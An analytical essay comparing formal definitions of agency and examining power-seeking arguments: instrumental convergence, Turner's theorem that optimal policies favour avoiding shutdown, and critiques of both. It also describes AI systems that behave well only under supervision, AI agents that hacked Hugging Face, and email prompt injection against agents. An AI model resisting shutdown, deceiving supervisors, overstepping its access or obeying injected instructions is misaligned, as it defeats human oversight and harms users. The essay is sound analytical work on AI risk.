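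Wentworth defines a search process as a part of a system that takes in a problem, from a fairly broad range of problems, and returns a plan that solves it. It need not try options one after another. It must be largely separate from the rest of the system, interacting with it only through the problem it receives and the plan it returns. The world model should also be a separate part, which takes in observations and responds to queries from the search process.

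Wentworth would give no credit to a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts, or to one that applies only when the system can observe its whole environment. Richens and colleagues' theorem has both limitations. Nayebi allows for hidden states and proves a result about memory, but doesn't show that the agent has a separate world model or search process.

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) adds a third part, a representation of the agent's values, and suggests how a theorem might work. We take a large class of policies, run each in many environments and keep those that perform well. We then ask how much agent structure the remaining policies must have. The environments have to be varied, because simple ones don't require an agent. For example, if every environment is a maze without loops, a policy of following the left-hand wall always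 gets out.

The main obstacle is that, for any policy, there is a table of stored actions that performs as well for a limited time. Altair proposes to exclude such tables by limiting the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, so with ten possible observations at each step, it needs 10²⁰ rows to cover sequences of twenty. A short policy that performs as well must be a compressed form of the table, and the hope is that the compression consists of a world model, planning and values. But if the limit is too strict, no policy that meets it will perform well.

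Altair doesn't regard this as a conjecture yet, because nobody has defined the degree of agent structure that the theorem would be about. Altair would find a disproof as exciting as a proof. If a policy could perform robustly well with nothing like an agent inside it, people who worry about AI would want to know.

### A small proved case

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* proves a modest result of this kind. It assumes that every policy runs on a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time, updating its state after each symbol. The state it ends in determines the action. In the theorem, one policy is more robust than another if its total success grows faster as we add more situations.

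Suppose a robot drives round a track with a fork in it, and its goals are sequences of left and right turns. There are two goals of length 1, four of length 2, and 2,097,150 up to length 20. A robot that always turns left achieves one goal of each length, so 20 altogether. Another robot has a table of all the sequences up to length 10, and turns left whenever its goal isn't in the table. It achieves 2,056 goals, but only one of each length above 10. A robot that reads the next instruction and turns that way achieves every goal.

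A table with a default action can't be more robust than the policy of always taking that action. So if a policy is more robust than every policy that always takes the same action, it isn't a table, and it must take each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs. An automaton has finitely many states, so it can do this only by going round loops as it reads, and it needs at least two distinct loops that lead to different actions. We can therefore infer something about how a policy works internally from how its success grows.

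Having two loops is a much weaker property than having a world model or a search process, as the post acknowledges. The robot that follows instructions has both loops but doesn't predict or plan anything. The proof also assumes a particular kind of machine, though a similar result holds for automata with a simple form of memory.

### Tangled models and plans

A reader of Wentworth's post described an algorithm that shows how hard a full theorem would be to prove. An ordinary planner uses its observations to work out which world model is most likely, then looks for a plan that does well in that model. The reader's algorithm begins with a rough plan and a batch of random world models. It adjusts the plan a little to suit each model, with bigger adjustments for models that fit the observations better. It then discards the models, draws a new batch and repeats.

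According to the reader, the algorithm should reach the same plan as the ordinary planner. But it never stores a best guess about the world, and someone who examined its code might struggle to tell the model from the planning. If so, good performance alone can't guarantee that a system has a separate world model.

But the tangled algorithm generally needs more computation, and the reader thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version must separate modelling from planning. In another of the reader's examples, a computer sends out robots each day and makes more copies of whichever did best. This improves the robots slowly, and it is hard to identify a world model in the system. To speed it up, engineers might train a program to predict how a robot would perform, then search for designs that it predicts will do well. The system would then have a clear world model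 and search process, acquired because they saved time.

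## The definitions compared on the same systems

The eight definitions often give different results for the same system. The table below shows the result of applying each definition to the eight test systems. Some verdicts come from the original sources, and the rest follow from applying the definitions as stated.

"Utility" stands for maximising expected utility, "average success" stands for Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, and "bits" stands for Yudkowsky's measure. "Return to target" is Flint's definition, "search" is Hubinger and colleagues' definition, and "adaptation" is Kenton and colleagues' definition. "Prediction" measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than a rival explanation does, and "many goals" is Richens and colleagues' definition.

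| System | Utility | Average success | Bits | Return to target | Search | Adaptation | Prediction | Many goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Yes | Very low | Depends on default | No | No | No | Depends on rival | No |
| Ball in a valley | Yes | Very low | Depends on default | Yes | No | No | Depends on rival | No |
| Capped bottle | Yes | Very low | Depends on default | Depends on target | No | Depends on counting its makers | Zero | No |
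| Thermostat | Yes | Very low | Depends on default | Yes, with heater and room | No | Depends on counting its makers | Depends on rival | No |
| Root-finding program | Yes | Very low | High | Yes | Yes | Depends on counting its makers | Depends on rival | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | Very low | High | Depends on opponent | Yes | Depends on whether it gets the new rules | High | No |
| Table of chess moves | Yes | Very low | High | Depends on opponent | No | Depends on counting its makers | High | No |
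| Language-model agent | Yes, but only tied for best | Probably higher | Depends on task | Depends on task | Depends on counting its notes | Depends on what counts as its policy | Depends on variables | Depends on goals and environment |

### What drives the disagreements

The utility column hardly separates the systems because it allows any utility function, however contrived. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that a policy is deterministic exactly when it is the only best policy for some combination of environment and goal. So we couldn't exclude the rock even by requiring a goal that its behaviour serves better than any other. A system that chooses at random, as language models usually do, would fail that requirement because it can at most tie for best.

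The result changes if we compare a policy only with others that have the same limitations. Suppose a driver wants to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has passed the first. She fails if she always exits, and also if she never does. If she tosses a coin at each exit, she succeeds a quarter of the time, and no other policy without memory does as well.

Flint's test changes the ball's position, and the ball rolls back to its target. The test of adaptation from Kenton and colleagues instead changes what the ball's movements lead to, and the ball fails because it rolls the same way as before.

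The capped bottle can score many bits without meeting Flint's definition of an optimising system for keeping its water in. The score compares what happens with the cap to what would have happened without it, whereas Flint's definition compares different states of the same capped bottle.

For the thermostat, the disagreement is over whether an agent has to search. In *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, Shimi, Campolo and Collman (2021) point out that Dennett counts thermostats as having beliefs and desires, although they run no internal search. But people who define goal-directedness by structure usually assume that it involves search. Shimi et al. conclude that neither category can contain the other unless we reject half of the literature.

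The root-finding program searches, and it recovers when someone overwrites its estimate. But if someone rewired the computer to add each correction instead of subtracting it, the program would move away from the root and never change its method. It therefore passes two tests that people associate with optimisation but, considered apart from its programmer, fails one associated with agency.

The chess engine and the table of moves get the same verdicts in every column that depends only on how they play chess. We could still tell them apart without looking inside, by changing the rules. If knights moved like bishops and we told both systems, the engine could search for good moves under the new rule, but the table would have no way to use it.

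A weak chess player is another difficult case. Flint regards goal-directed agents as a subset of optimising systems. Shimi and colleagues object that a system can pursue a goal without being competent enough to reach it. Someone who loses every game to a grandmaster may be trying hard to win, and "wants to win" may predict their moves well, but the games don't tend towards a win.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the prediction-based definition by Orseau and colleagues. One is that a goal can't shorten the description of a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, since that description is already as short as possible. This is mostly a lack of data, so observing more choices would help. The more serious objection is that the definition depends only on what a system actually does, so it may classify a lucky fit, like the rock that exactly blocks a pipe, as the pursuit of a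 goal.

Most of the verdicts on the language-model agent are conditional, because nobody has settled whether its written notes are part of the agent or what counts as a change in its policy.

### What each definition requires

| Definition | Behaviour or structure | Whole system or part | Yes-or-no or graded | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Behaviour | Part | Yes-or-no | The allowed utility functions and the system's beliefs |
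| Average success | Behaviour | Part | Graded | A reference machine |
| Bits | Behaviour | Either | Graded | A preference ordering and a default distribution |
| Return to target | Behaviour | Whole | Yes-or-no, with degrees of robustness | A target set and the variables that describe the system |
| Search | Structure | Part | Yes-or-no | A standard for what counts as searching and as representing an objective |
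| Adaptation | Behaviour when effects change | Part | Yes-or-no | A set of variables, with the mechanisms marked |
| Prediction | Behaviour | Part | Graded | Candidate goals and a rival explanation |
| Many goals | Behaviour | Part | Graded by goal depth and failure rate | A set of goals and an environment |

A graded definition can give the thermostat an intermediate score. With a yes-or-no definition, people tend to handle such cases by changing what they count as part of the system, as Kenton and colleagues do when they include the thermostat's designers. Flint's definition doesn't require dividing the system at all, but someone who wants to switch off the optimiser still has to work out which part of the system it is.

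Every definition requires something, as the last column shows. The search definition requires the least, since it needs neither a goal nor a way to measure outcomes, but applying it means understanding how the system works internally.

### Agency relative to a reference frame

Abel and colleagues argue that, for agency, the last column can never be empty. They start from a 2009 account by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, which requires an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, to actively regulate its exchanges with them, and to do so according to norms that it can meet or fail to meet. Abel and colleagues split the requirement about norms in two, which gives four conditions: a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, a goal, and adapting in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice.

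Most systems have several plausible boundaries. In an example from Jiang, a learning program processes its observations with a neural network. We could draw the boundary around the whole network and the program's random number generator, or only around the last few layers. The best policy can change depending on which boundary we choose.

The source of an action is sometimes obvious. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. To define this difference precisely, Abel and colleagues use Kenton and colleagues' method, whose results depend on the variables in the model.

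Barandiaran and colleagues say that a person with involuntary tremors isn't acting, because there is no norm by which a tremor succeeds or fails. But an observer could invent a goal for the tremor, such as "shake five times a second". We need a principle for dismissing that goal, and Abel and colleagues argue that the behaviour itself doesn't supply one.

The same problem arises for adaptation. We could say that a thermostat adapts because it changes its output when the room cools, or that it never adapts because it always applies the same rule. Abel et al. (2023) showed that every policy can be described either way, depending on which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

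Abel and colleagues conclude that every measurement of agency depends on the frame, but they don't prove this formally. Their claims about the separate conditions are narrower than that conclusion, covering "many" systems, "nearly all" of them, or only some cases. The verdict on whether a system is an agent can also stay the same while the conditions vary. Suppose that in one frame the rock moves itself but has no meaningful goal, and in another it has a goal but gravity moves it. Both conditions depend on the frame, but the rock isn't an agent in either frame.

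The claim about boundaries is also open to dispute, because Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to mark its own boundary. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) explains that if an outside agent had to mark the boundary, another agent would have to mark that agent's boundary, and so on.

*A Matter of Time* makes a related point about *Markov blankets*, which Abel and colleagues suggest as one tool for drawing boundaries. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates inside from outside, so that once we know their values, learning about one side gives us no further information about the other. The paper argues that such a blanket is meaningful only once we have identified a living organisation by how it maintains itself. This may well remove one choice for animals and plants. It doesn't help with a chess engine, which doesn't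 maintain itself, unless we accept that no chess engine could be an agent.

### Relative or arbitrary

Brett Kagan and colleagues reject frame-dependence in a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They object that it makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

This doesn't follow in general, because velocity depends on a frame and is still objective. Suppose two cars travel in the same direction at 100 and 80 kilometres an hour. Seen from a lorry doing 90 in that direction, one car moves forwards at 10 and the other backwards at 10. Anyone can convert between velocities relative to the road and velocities relative to the lorry by adding or subtracting 90, and everyone agrees that one car is 20 kilometres an hour faster than the other.

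Measures of agency are like velocity in that people who use the same frame get the same answer. Unlike velocity, they generally have no rule for converting between frames, and a change of frame can reverse which of two systems scores higher. For example, suppose two mice are in a maze where the cheese is equally often on the left and on the right. One always goes left and the other always goes to the cheese. Under MacDermott and colleagues' measure, if the only variable is whether the mouse gets cheese, the first mouse scores 0 bits and the second scores 1. If the only variable is which side the mouse ends up on, the first scores 1 and the second 0.

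But the results aren't arbitrary. The two frames correspond to different questions, whether a mouse is seeking cheese and whether it is seeking a particular side, and both sets of answers are correct. When the model includes both variables, each mouse scores 1. The problem arises when someone asks how much of an agent a mouse is without specifying what it might be pursuing.

Kenton and colleagues advise choosing a frame whose variables represent things we care about or ways of influencing them. We should know how to measure and change each variable, and no value of one should rule out a value of another. These criteria exclude many contrived frames but leave open how much detail to include.

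*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (April 2026) gives a more formal definition. Whether a system counts as an agent depends on the "lenses" (simplified descriptions of the system), how far ahead we look, and the policy that maintains the system. The maintenance policy matters because many objects last only while something keeps them going. To be an agent, a system must have states from which it can remain within safe limits, its simplified description must behave like that of a stable object, and its actions must affect what a lens shows.

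The paper argues that this relativity isn't an arbitrary effect of the observer, because the paper compares systems only under matching choices. Physicists treat velocity the same way. But one definition that needs a frame doesn't prove that every definition does, so Abel and colleagues' general claim has been argued for but not proved.

### A condition on information processing

Kagan and colleagues propose a condition that a system must meet to be an agent under a range of plausible definitions. They don't endorse any one definition or claim that the condition is sufficient. The condition concerns how a system transforms its input *I* into a response *R*, and they distinguish three classes.

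| Class | Rule, apart from random noise | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I | *R*(*t*) = α(*t*) *I*(*t*) | The system scales its input and remembers nothing |
| II | *R*(*t*) = *T*[*I*(*t*)] | The system can have a memory, but its rule *T* is fixed |
| III | *R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ], with *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ) | The rule changes in response to the system's own output |

Only Class III systems can be agents. Whether a system belongs to Class III doesn't depend on what it is made of, so the same test applies to a computer program and to neurons in a dish.

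To show that the classes differ measurably, Kagan and colleagues simulated a thermostat, a *memristor* (an electrical component whose resistance depends on past current or voltage), and a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity. They plotted each device's output against a repeating input. The thermostat produced two fixed responses. The ordinary memristor repeatedly traced the same loop, which is a sign of memory. The self-adjusting memristor's loop gradually drifted because its response to the same input was changing. Its output also lagged further and further behind its input, while the ordinary memristor's lag was constant and the thermostat had none.

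The thermostat is a poor test case because the simulated one switches on and off at regular intervals regardless of its input. An ordinary thermostat responds to the temperature, and it often has a little memory, because it stays in its current state while the temperature is between its switch-on and switch-off points. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats under Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also just switch between on and off, under Class II.

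A deeper problem is that the boundary between Classes II and III depends on what we count as memory. Suppose an amplifier starts by doubling its input and lowers its multiplier by 10% after every loud output. If it receives an input of 5 three times, and all its outputs count as loud, they are 10, 9 and 8.1. If the multiplier is part of the amplifier's rule, the rule changes and the amplifier belongs to Class III. But if we treat the multiplier as a number in its memory, the rule is always "multiply by the stored number, and lower that number after a loud output", so the amplifier belongs to Class II. Abel and colleagues describe this choice under adaptation. The proposal is therefore still frame-dependent, although we could remove the ambiguity by agreeing in advance on what counts as memory.

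Even with such an agreement, the condition doesn't constrain all eight definitions. A gigantic table of stored answers never changes its rule, yet it could score as high on universal intelligence as any computable agent, at least for a limited time, and it could also meet Richens and colleagues' definition. The condition fits Kenton and colleagues' definition much better, since under that definition a frozen policy generally isn't an agent but the training process that changes it is. In practice, the condition favours definitions that require adaptation over those that require only good performance.

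### Which definitions conflict

Some pairs of definitions can give different results for the same system and both be right. The chess engine does well when measured in bits, which measure success at one task, and badly on universal intelligence, which measures success across many. A heated room can be an optimising system under Flint's definition, which covers the whole room, even though no part of it searches, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. MacDermott and colleagues' definition, which is based on prediction, measures to what extent a system is optimising a goal, while Richens and colleagues' definition, which is based on competence, specifies how well a system must do at goals it is given. A person who plays chess all day might score very high on MacDermott and colleagues' measure and do very badly at most of the goals in Richens and colleagues' definition.

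The adaptation and prediction definitions do conflict over the rock in the pipe, because both are meant to distinguish real pursuit of a goal from accident. They conflict less if we also measure prediction under changed conditions. Once we widen the pipe, assuming that the rock wants to block it no longer helps us predict what the rock will do.

It is harder to settle whether predicting a system's behaviour is enough to call it an agent. Dennett holds that what happens inside a system doesn't matter as long as treating it as rational predicts its behaviour. Ohmura and colleagues reply that predicting behaviour is different from finding what causes it, and that an observer's verdict may depend on how much agency the observer assumed at the start. They distinguish pursuing a goal, switching goals, generating goals and being the true initiator of one's acts. They think most definitions based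 on prediction start from the simplest of these.

Ohmura and colleagues' model has two levels. The upper level changes states such as beliefs and desires according to its own laws, and feedback then adjusts the physical level to match. A lookup table that only reproduced such a system's behaviour would not be the same kind of agent. But the model still requires a boundary between system and environment, which Ohmura and colleagues take as given.

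Barandiaran and colleagues disagree with several of the eight definitions about where goals come from. They say that a system shouldn't serve as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as an externally fixed function to optimise. Legg and Hutter supply the goals as rewards, and Richens and colleagues supply them as inputs. A language-model agent that carried out every instruction perfectly but never formed a goal of its own would be close to the ideal in Richens and colleagues' definition, but Barandiaran and colleagues wouldn't count it as an agent.

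## Rigorous and informal definitions in arguments about AI risk

Many people who worry about AI expect capable systems to seek power. They have argued for this both in ordinary language and with a theorem, so we can compare what each argument achieves.

### Power-seeking in ordinary language

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the usual examples. A robot can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off or destroyed. An agent that wants paperclips will resist attempts to change that goal, because the change would probably mean fewer paperclips. Resources, information and better reasoning also help with almost any goal. All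 of these give an agent more power to get what it wants.

The thesis supports a longer argument that *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) takes from Joe Carlsmith. According to this argument, by 2070 people will be able to build sufficiently powerful and agentic AI systems at a reasonable cost, and will have strong incentives to do so. Aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned systems would seek power over humans, and the problem would grow until humanity had lost all its power, which would be an existential catastrophe.

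*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that training might strengthen a system's desire for power. A system that wanted power would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. This would earn it high rewards, which would reinforce the goals that had led it to seek them.

Bostrom's thesis could mean that power would help with many goals, or that many agents would actually pursue it. Thorstad points out that the argument for AI risk needs the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Thorstad found this gap by reading carefully, without mathematics.

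### The theorem on optimal policies

Some critics think people expect AI to seek power only because they imagine it as human. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) examines whether there is a better reason for this expectation. The paper represents a highly intelligent agent by an optimal policy. The agent's environment has finitely many states, each with a reward, and the agent can always see which state it is in.

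Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room and settle at place A or place B. It maximises only its long-run average reward. If the rewards for being off, at A and at B are 1, 2 and 3 in some order, there are six possible reward functions.

| Off | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room |
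| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room |

The agent should stay on for four of the six possible orders. If the room had nine places to settle instead of two, the agent should stay on for nine tenths of the possible orders.

The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutting down best, swapping the rewards for being off and being at A makes entering the room best. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many of them favour the room as favour shutting down. Turner and colleagues extend this to any two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after the other, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the action with more options. This is what they mean by saying that optimal policies "tend to" keep options open.

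They define the *power* of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the immediate reward at *s*. Each step into the future multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. E is an average over reward functions, and the factor in front turns a total into an average per step. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, being off has a power of ½. Being at A, with the choice of staying or moving to B, has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such rewards. In a room with nine connected places, the power would be 0.9.

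The paper applies the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, with arbitrary rewards in place of the usual score. If Pac-Man goes left in a certain position, a ghost kills him and the game ends. If he goes in another direction, the game can continue in thousands of different ways. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most are nothing like the real score.

This result is an advance on the informal argument because the tendency follows from the layout of the environment, without assuming that the agent fears death or loves control. However, the result depends on several assumptions that the informal argument leaves vague.

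### Optimality and the choice of goals

Later work has done more to remove the assumption of optimality than any other assumption. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, requires only that changing some parameter can redirect the system's choices, much as in Flint's idea of retargetability. In one example, a rule takes a number from 1 to 6, chooses A if the number is 1, and otherwise chooses B. The rule isn't optimising anything, but it chooses B for five of the six numbers. The result wouldn't apply to a rule that always chose A, because that rule would not be retargetable.

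Turner has since written that both papers mistakenly treat reward as what a trained agent pursues, the original strongly and the later one less so. To get from "most parameters" to "probably", we also have to know how the parameter is determined. In the example with six numbers, the rule chooses B with probability five sixths if someone rolls a fair die to pick the number, but it always chooses A if an engineer sets the number to 1.

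Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that counting every rearrangement of the rewards equally is a choice, and that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice. But in the summary of a later thesis, Turner (2022) concludes that an agent "would very probably resist correction" because most goals conflict with ours. A count of goals is not enough to support this conclusion, which also depends on how likely each goal is.

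Thorstad illustrates the objection with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Someone might value these at 1 and −100. Swapping the values gives a person who enjoys robbery, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options makes most rearrangements favour a crime, but doesn't make crime more likely. Thorstad argues that, similarly, an AI trained on reasonable data doesn't need luck to avoid having randomly rearranged values.

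I find no gap in this as a reply to the counting argument, but it doesn't show that trained systems will have good values.

 The question becomes how training selects goals, and that is a better question than whether "most" goals favour power.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to extend the theorem to account for training. They assume an agent's learned goal is drawn at random from those that fit its behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour.

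The agent then faces a situation unlike any in its training, where it can shut down or carry on. The training data place no limits on the rewards of states the agent has never visited, so rearranging those rewards gives another goal that fits the data equally well. In this version, the agent gets the reward for shutting down only once, but it can return to other states repeatedly. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, staying in a state forever is worth ten times its reward. Shutting down can be best only if its reward is higher than that of every state the agent can stay in. If there are *n* such states, swapping the shutdown reward with that of each state in turn converts each goal that favours shutdown into *n* different goals that favour carrying on. So at least *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) of the goals favour carrying on, which is 90% for nine states.

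The 90% figure depends on simplifying assumptions, so it isn't a forecast. The assumptions Krakovna and Kramar list include that the agent learns a goal, that the choice among goals is random, and that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it knows from training. The CoinRun experiment casts doubt on the assumption that the choice is random. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Reaching the end was the wrong goal, but it was simple and closely related to the training, not an arbitrary rearrangement of rewards.

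### Counting states and defining power

The theorem also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland has nine states and the room still has two places, the highest of the eleven rewards is in Dreamland nine times out of eleven, so the theorem now implies that going to sleep is usually optimal.

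That conclusion, if right, would give engineers an easy way to make agents stand down. If it is wrong, that is probably because a sensible agent would value all the dreams about equally. But then we can't treat the states as interchangeable, so the original count no longer supports its conclusion either. Yudkowsky's measure had the same difficulty with the spreading gas, because the gas's score depended on what we counted as an outcome.

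Power in the theorem's sense is also different from power over people. Having more options helps an agent whether it wants to save the whales or help humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but add that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power disempowers others. Thorstad cites an argument by Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

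An agent may not take the action that gives it the most power in the formal sense. Turner and colleagues point out that power depends on an average over goals, not on how many goals favour each action. Suppose one door leads to something worth 10 to one goal in ten and nothing to the others, and a second door leads to something worth ½ to every goal. The first door gives more power because it is worth 1 on average, but nine goals in ten favour the second.

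Tarsney tries to defend the correct part of the idea using weaker assumptions. These are that the agent maximises expected utility over the final outcomes of a finite series of choices, and that we know so little about its goals that we treat all outcomes alike. Tarsney concludes that power is useful for most goals in this setting, but that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing more about what it wants.

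For example, suppose one option guarantees outcome *x* and another is a coin toss between *y* and *z*. If agents typically value one outcome highly and care little for the other two, the toss is better for two thirds of them. If they typically dread one outcome and like the other two about equally, *x* is better for two thirds. Both assumptions treat *x*, *y* and *z* alike, but they give opposite predictions about which option most agents prefer.

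The difficulty disappears when an agent can gain absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome it likes does at least as well as it would with any other option, whatever its goals. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This supports part of the original worry, but only for systems far more capable than the people around them.

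Thorstad's own evidence that such systems would restrain themselves is fairly weak. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, the language model GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a refusal in conversation is little evidence of how a system would act over a long period. The AI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 show that what AI systems do can differ from what people want, though that hack was far less serious than disempowering humanity.

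### Theory before experiments

The history of this theorem could support either side in a wider dispute about whether mathematics is a good way to study advanced AI. Altair (2025) argues in *Agent foundations* that it is. Scientists usually observe something and look for the laws behind it. With AI, Altair thinks we already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the rules of the learning algorithms. But we don't know their consequences, for example what fraction of AI systems will undergo instrumental convergence. We can't experiment on very powerful agents because none exist, and creating one to study it could be fatal.

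Altair compares the work to computer science. Alan Turing didn't need experiments to work out what machines can compute, and people developed much of the theory of quantum computing before they could build a quantum computer. Altair accepts that such theory takes some experience of the world, but thinks researchers already have enough experience of agents.

A commenter on Altair's post objects that experiments are how we find out whether a mathematical framework describes anything real. They add that people remember the elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger number that didn't. They also argue that there are things to test, since humans are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and researchers can cheaply run experiments on current AI models. The commenter asks why we should trust a theory of agency about the first dangerous AI if it explains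 nothing about humans or current models.

Another reader replied that many of our most basic concepts came from thought, including Einstein's account of simultaneity, information theory and Turing's machines. The reader added that most experiments fail too, so the number of failed theories doesn't show that theorising is a mistake. The commenter answered that those theories succeeded because scientists then checked them against observations, corrected them and discarded the ones that failed.

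The historical examples show that people can arrive at the right concept by thinking, but not that they can reliably distinguish it from a wrong one that way. Thought experiments can provide a check, as Dreamland did by revealing a weakness in the power-seeking argument that no laboratory had found. Some questions do need data, including Altair's own example of what fraction of trained systems resist shutdown. That fraction depends on how people train the systems, so it would help to train many and count how many resist.

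Altair also wrote that existing models didn't display the phenomenon of interest. That claim was easier to defend in August 2025 than it is now, after the attack on Hugging Face.

Levine gives mathematics a role that is easier to connect to practice. Engineers define the behaviour they want, measure it, train for it, test it and deploy the system, and failures in use send them back to an earlier stage. If the makers of a content recommender want it to benefit users, for example, but never define "benefit" and instead measure the time people spend on the platform, it can score well by making users angry or addicted. Levine hopes for definitions of three properties: whether people can understand a system's internal concepts, whether they can predictably change its behaviour, and whether it interacts with people and other AIs in ways that turn out well.

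A formal definition can still be the wrong one. In another of Levine's examples, a tool for proving inequalities produces a correct, computer-checked proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. The proof checker can't detect the mistake because it is in the statement rather than the proof. The mistake becomes apparent when the tool is deployed, and someone then has to revise the definition.

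### Momentum and evolutionary fitness

A deeper disagreement is about what kind of concept agency is. In 2018, Richard Ngo contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but biologists can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Ngo doubted that intelligence is more like momentum, a view he called *realism about rationality*. Human minds and neural networks are both messy, so a theory of ideal agents might not describe either very well.

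One reply described two imaginary groups of early astronomers, one insisting that the planets move in circles and the other that nature is too complicated for any simple rule. The first group was wrong about the circles, but the people who eventually explained the planets' motion had more in common with it than with the second. Ngo answered that planets are an unusually favourable case, and that someone who wants to know what makes people happy or a new company succeed may learn more from trying things out than from elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications.

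Definitions of agency may be useful in a similar way to fitness in biology. Biologists can't derive an organism's fitness from its traits, but they can measure it and then calculate exactly what follows. For example, if one variant of a gene leaves 10% more copies per generation than the other, it will go from 1% of the population to half in about 48 generations. Similarly, the power-seeking theorem doesn't predict which goals an AI will have, but if someone could measure how often training produces each kind of goal, the theorem could help work out the consequences.

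Another participant compared the hoped-for theory of intelligence to complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. If a problem takes exponential time, a general method will work only on small cases, so an engineer should look for special cases. This result alone doesn't give the engineer the best way to solve the problem. A theory of agents might similarly set limits on what safety guarantees are possible without predicting exactly what any system will do.

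In 2020, Ngo restated the disagreement as one about how much we can learn about the AI systems we are worried about by studying the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. This question is more precise than whether rationality is "real". The formula for an object falling without air resistance works well for a stone and poorly for a feather, although both obey the same laws. AIXI and optimal policies are also limiting cases, and their usefulness depends on how closely real systems approach them in the respects that matter.

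Ngo later wrote that he now endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised. He even thinks we should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. His change of mind is a reason to look at the arguments again, but the difficulty about limiting cases remains and has to be resolved separately for each theorem.

### Working definitions

People can also study or argue about agents without a formal definition. Foster describes an agent as having four components: a goal, a *policy generator* that works out courses of action, a memory, and an interface through which the agent observes and acts. The description looks mathematical, but Foster deliberately leaves open what form the generator takes, how to represent past observations, and what it means to satisfy a goal.

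A language-model agent uses the same mechanism to interpret its owner's instructions and the text of an incoming email, so an attacker can redirect it by hiding instructions in the email. Foster's division still helps here because it lets us ask which observations should be allowed to change the agent's goal, and engineers can start work on that question without a theory of what goals are.

When a word is defined informally, its meaning can change in the middle of an argument. A system that values green tea slightly too much is "misaligned" on most definitions, and engineers will plausibly build many systems with faults of that size. Thorstad points out that the argument for catastrophe depends on a far worse fault, such as giving much too little weight to the disempowerment of humans. Evidence for mild misalignment doesn't establish the severe kind. Formal definitions make this shift easier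 to notice, but readers can still mistake a theorem about POWER for one about control over people.

Numbers can also give readers false confidence. "At least 90% of goals favour avoiding shutdown" sounds like a measurement, but the 90% comes from assuming nine suitable states and counting all rearrangements equally. Carlsmith's "some such misaligned systems" is vaguer, so it is less likely to mislead readers this way.

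A definition made for one purpose may also leave out systems that matter for another. Foster excludes programs that keep a group of computers in a desired state by applying fixed corrections, and trading systems that carry out strategies people wrote in advance. This makes sense for studying the new problems that arise when a system devises its own course of action. But Levine worries that competition will push people to hand over decisions to systems they don't understand, such as a trading bot whose creators can't say why it makes money. Handing over decisions this way could weaken human control whether or not the bot counts as an agent.

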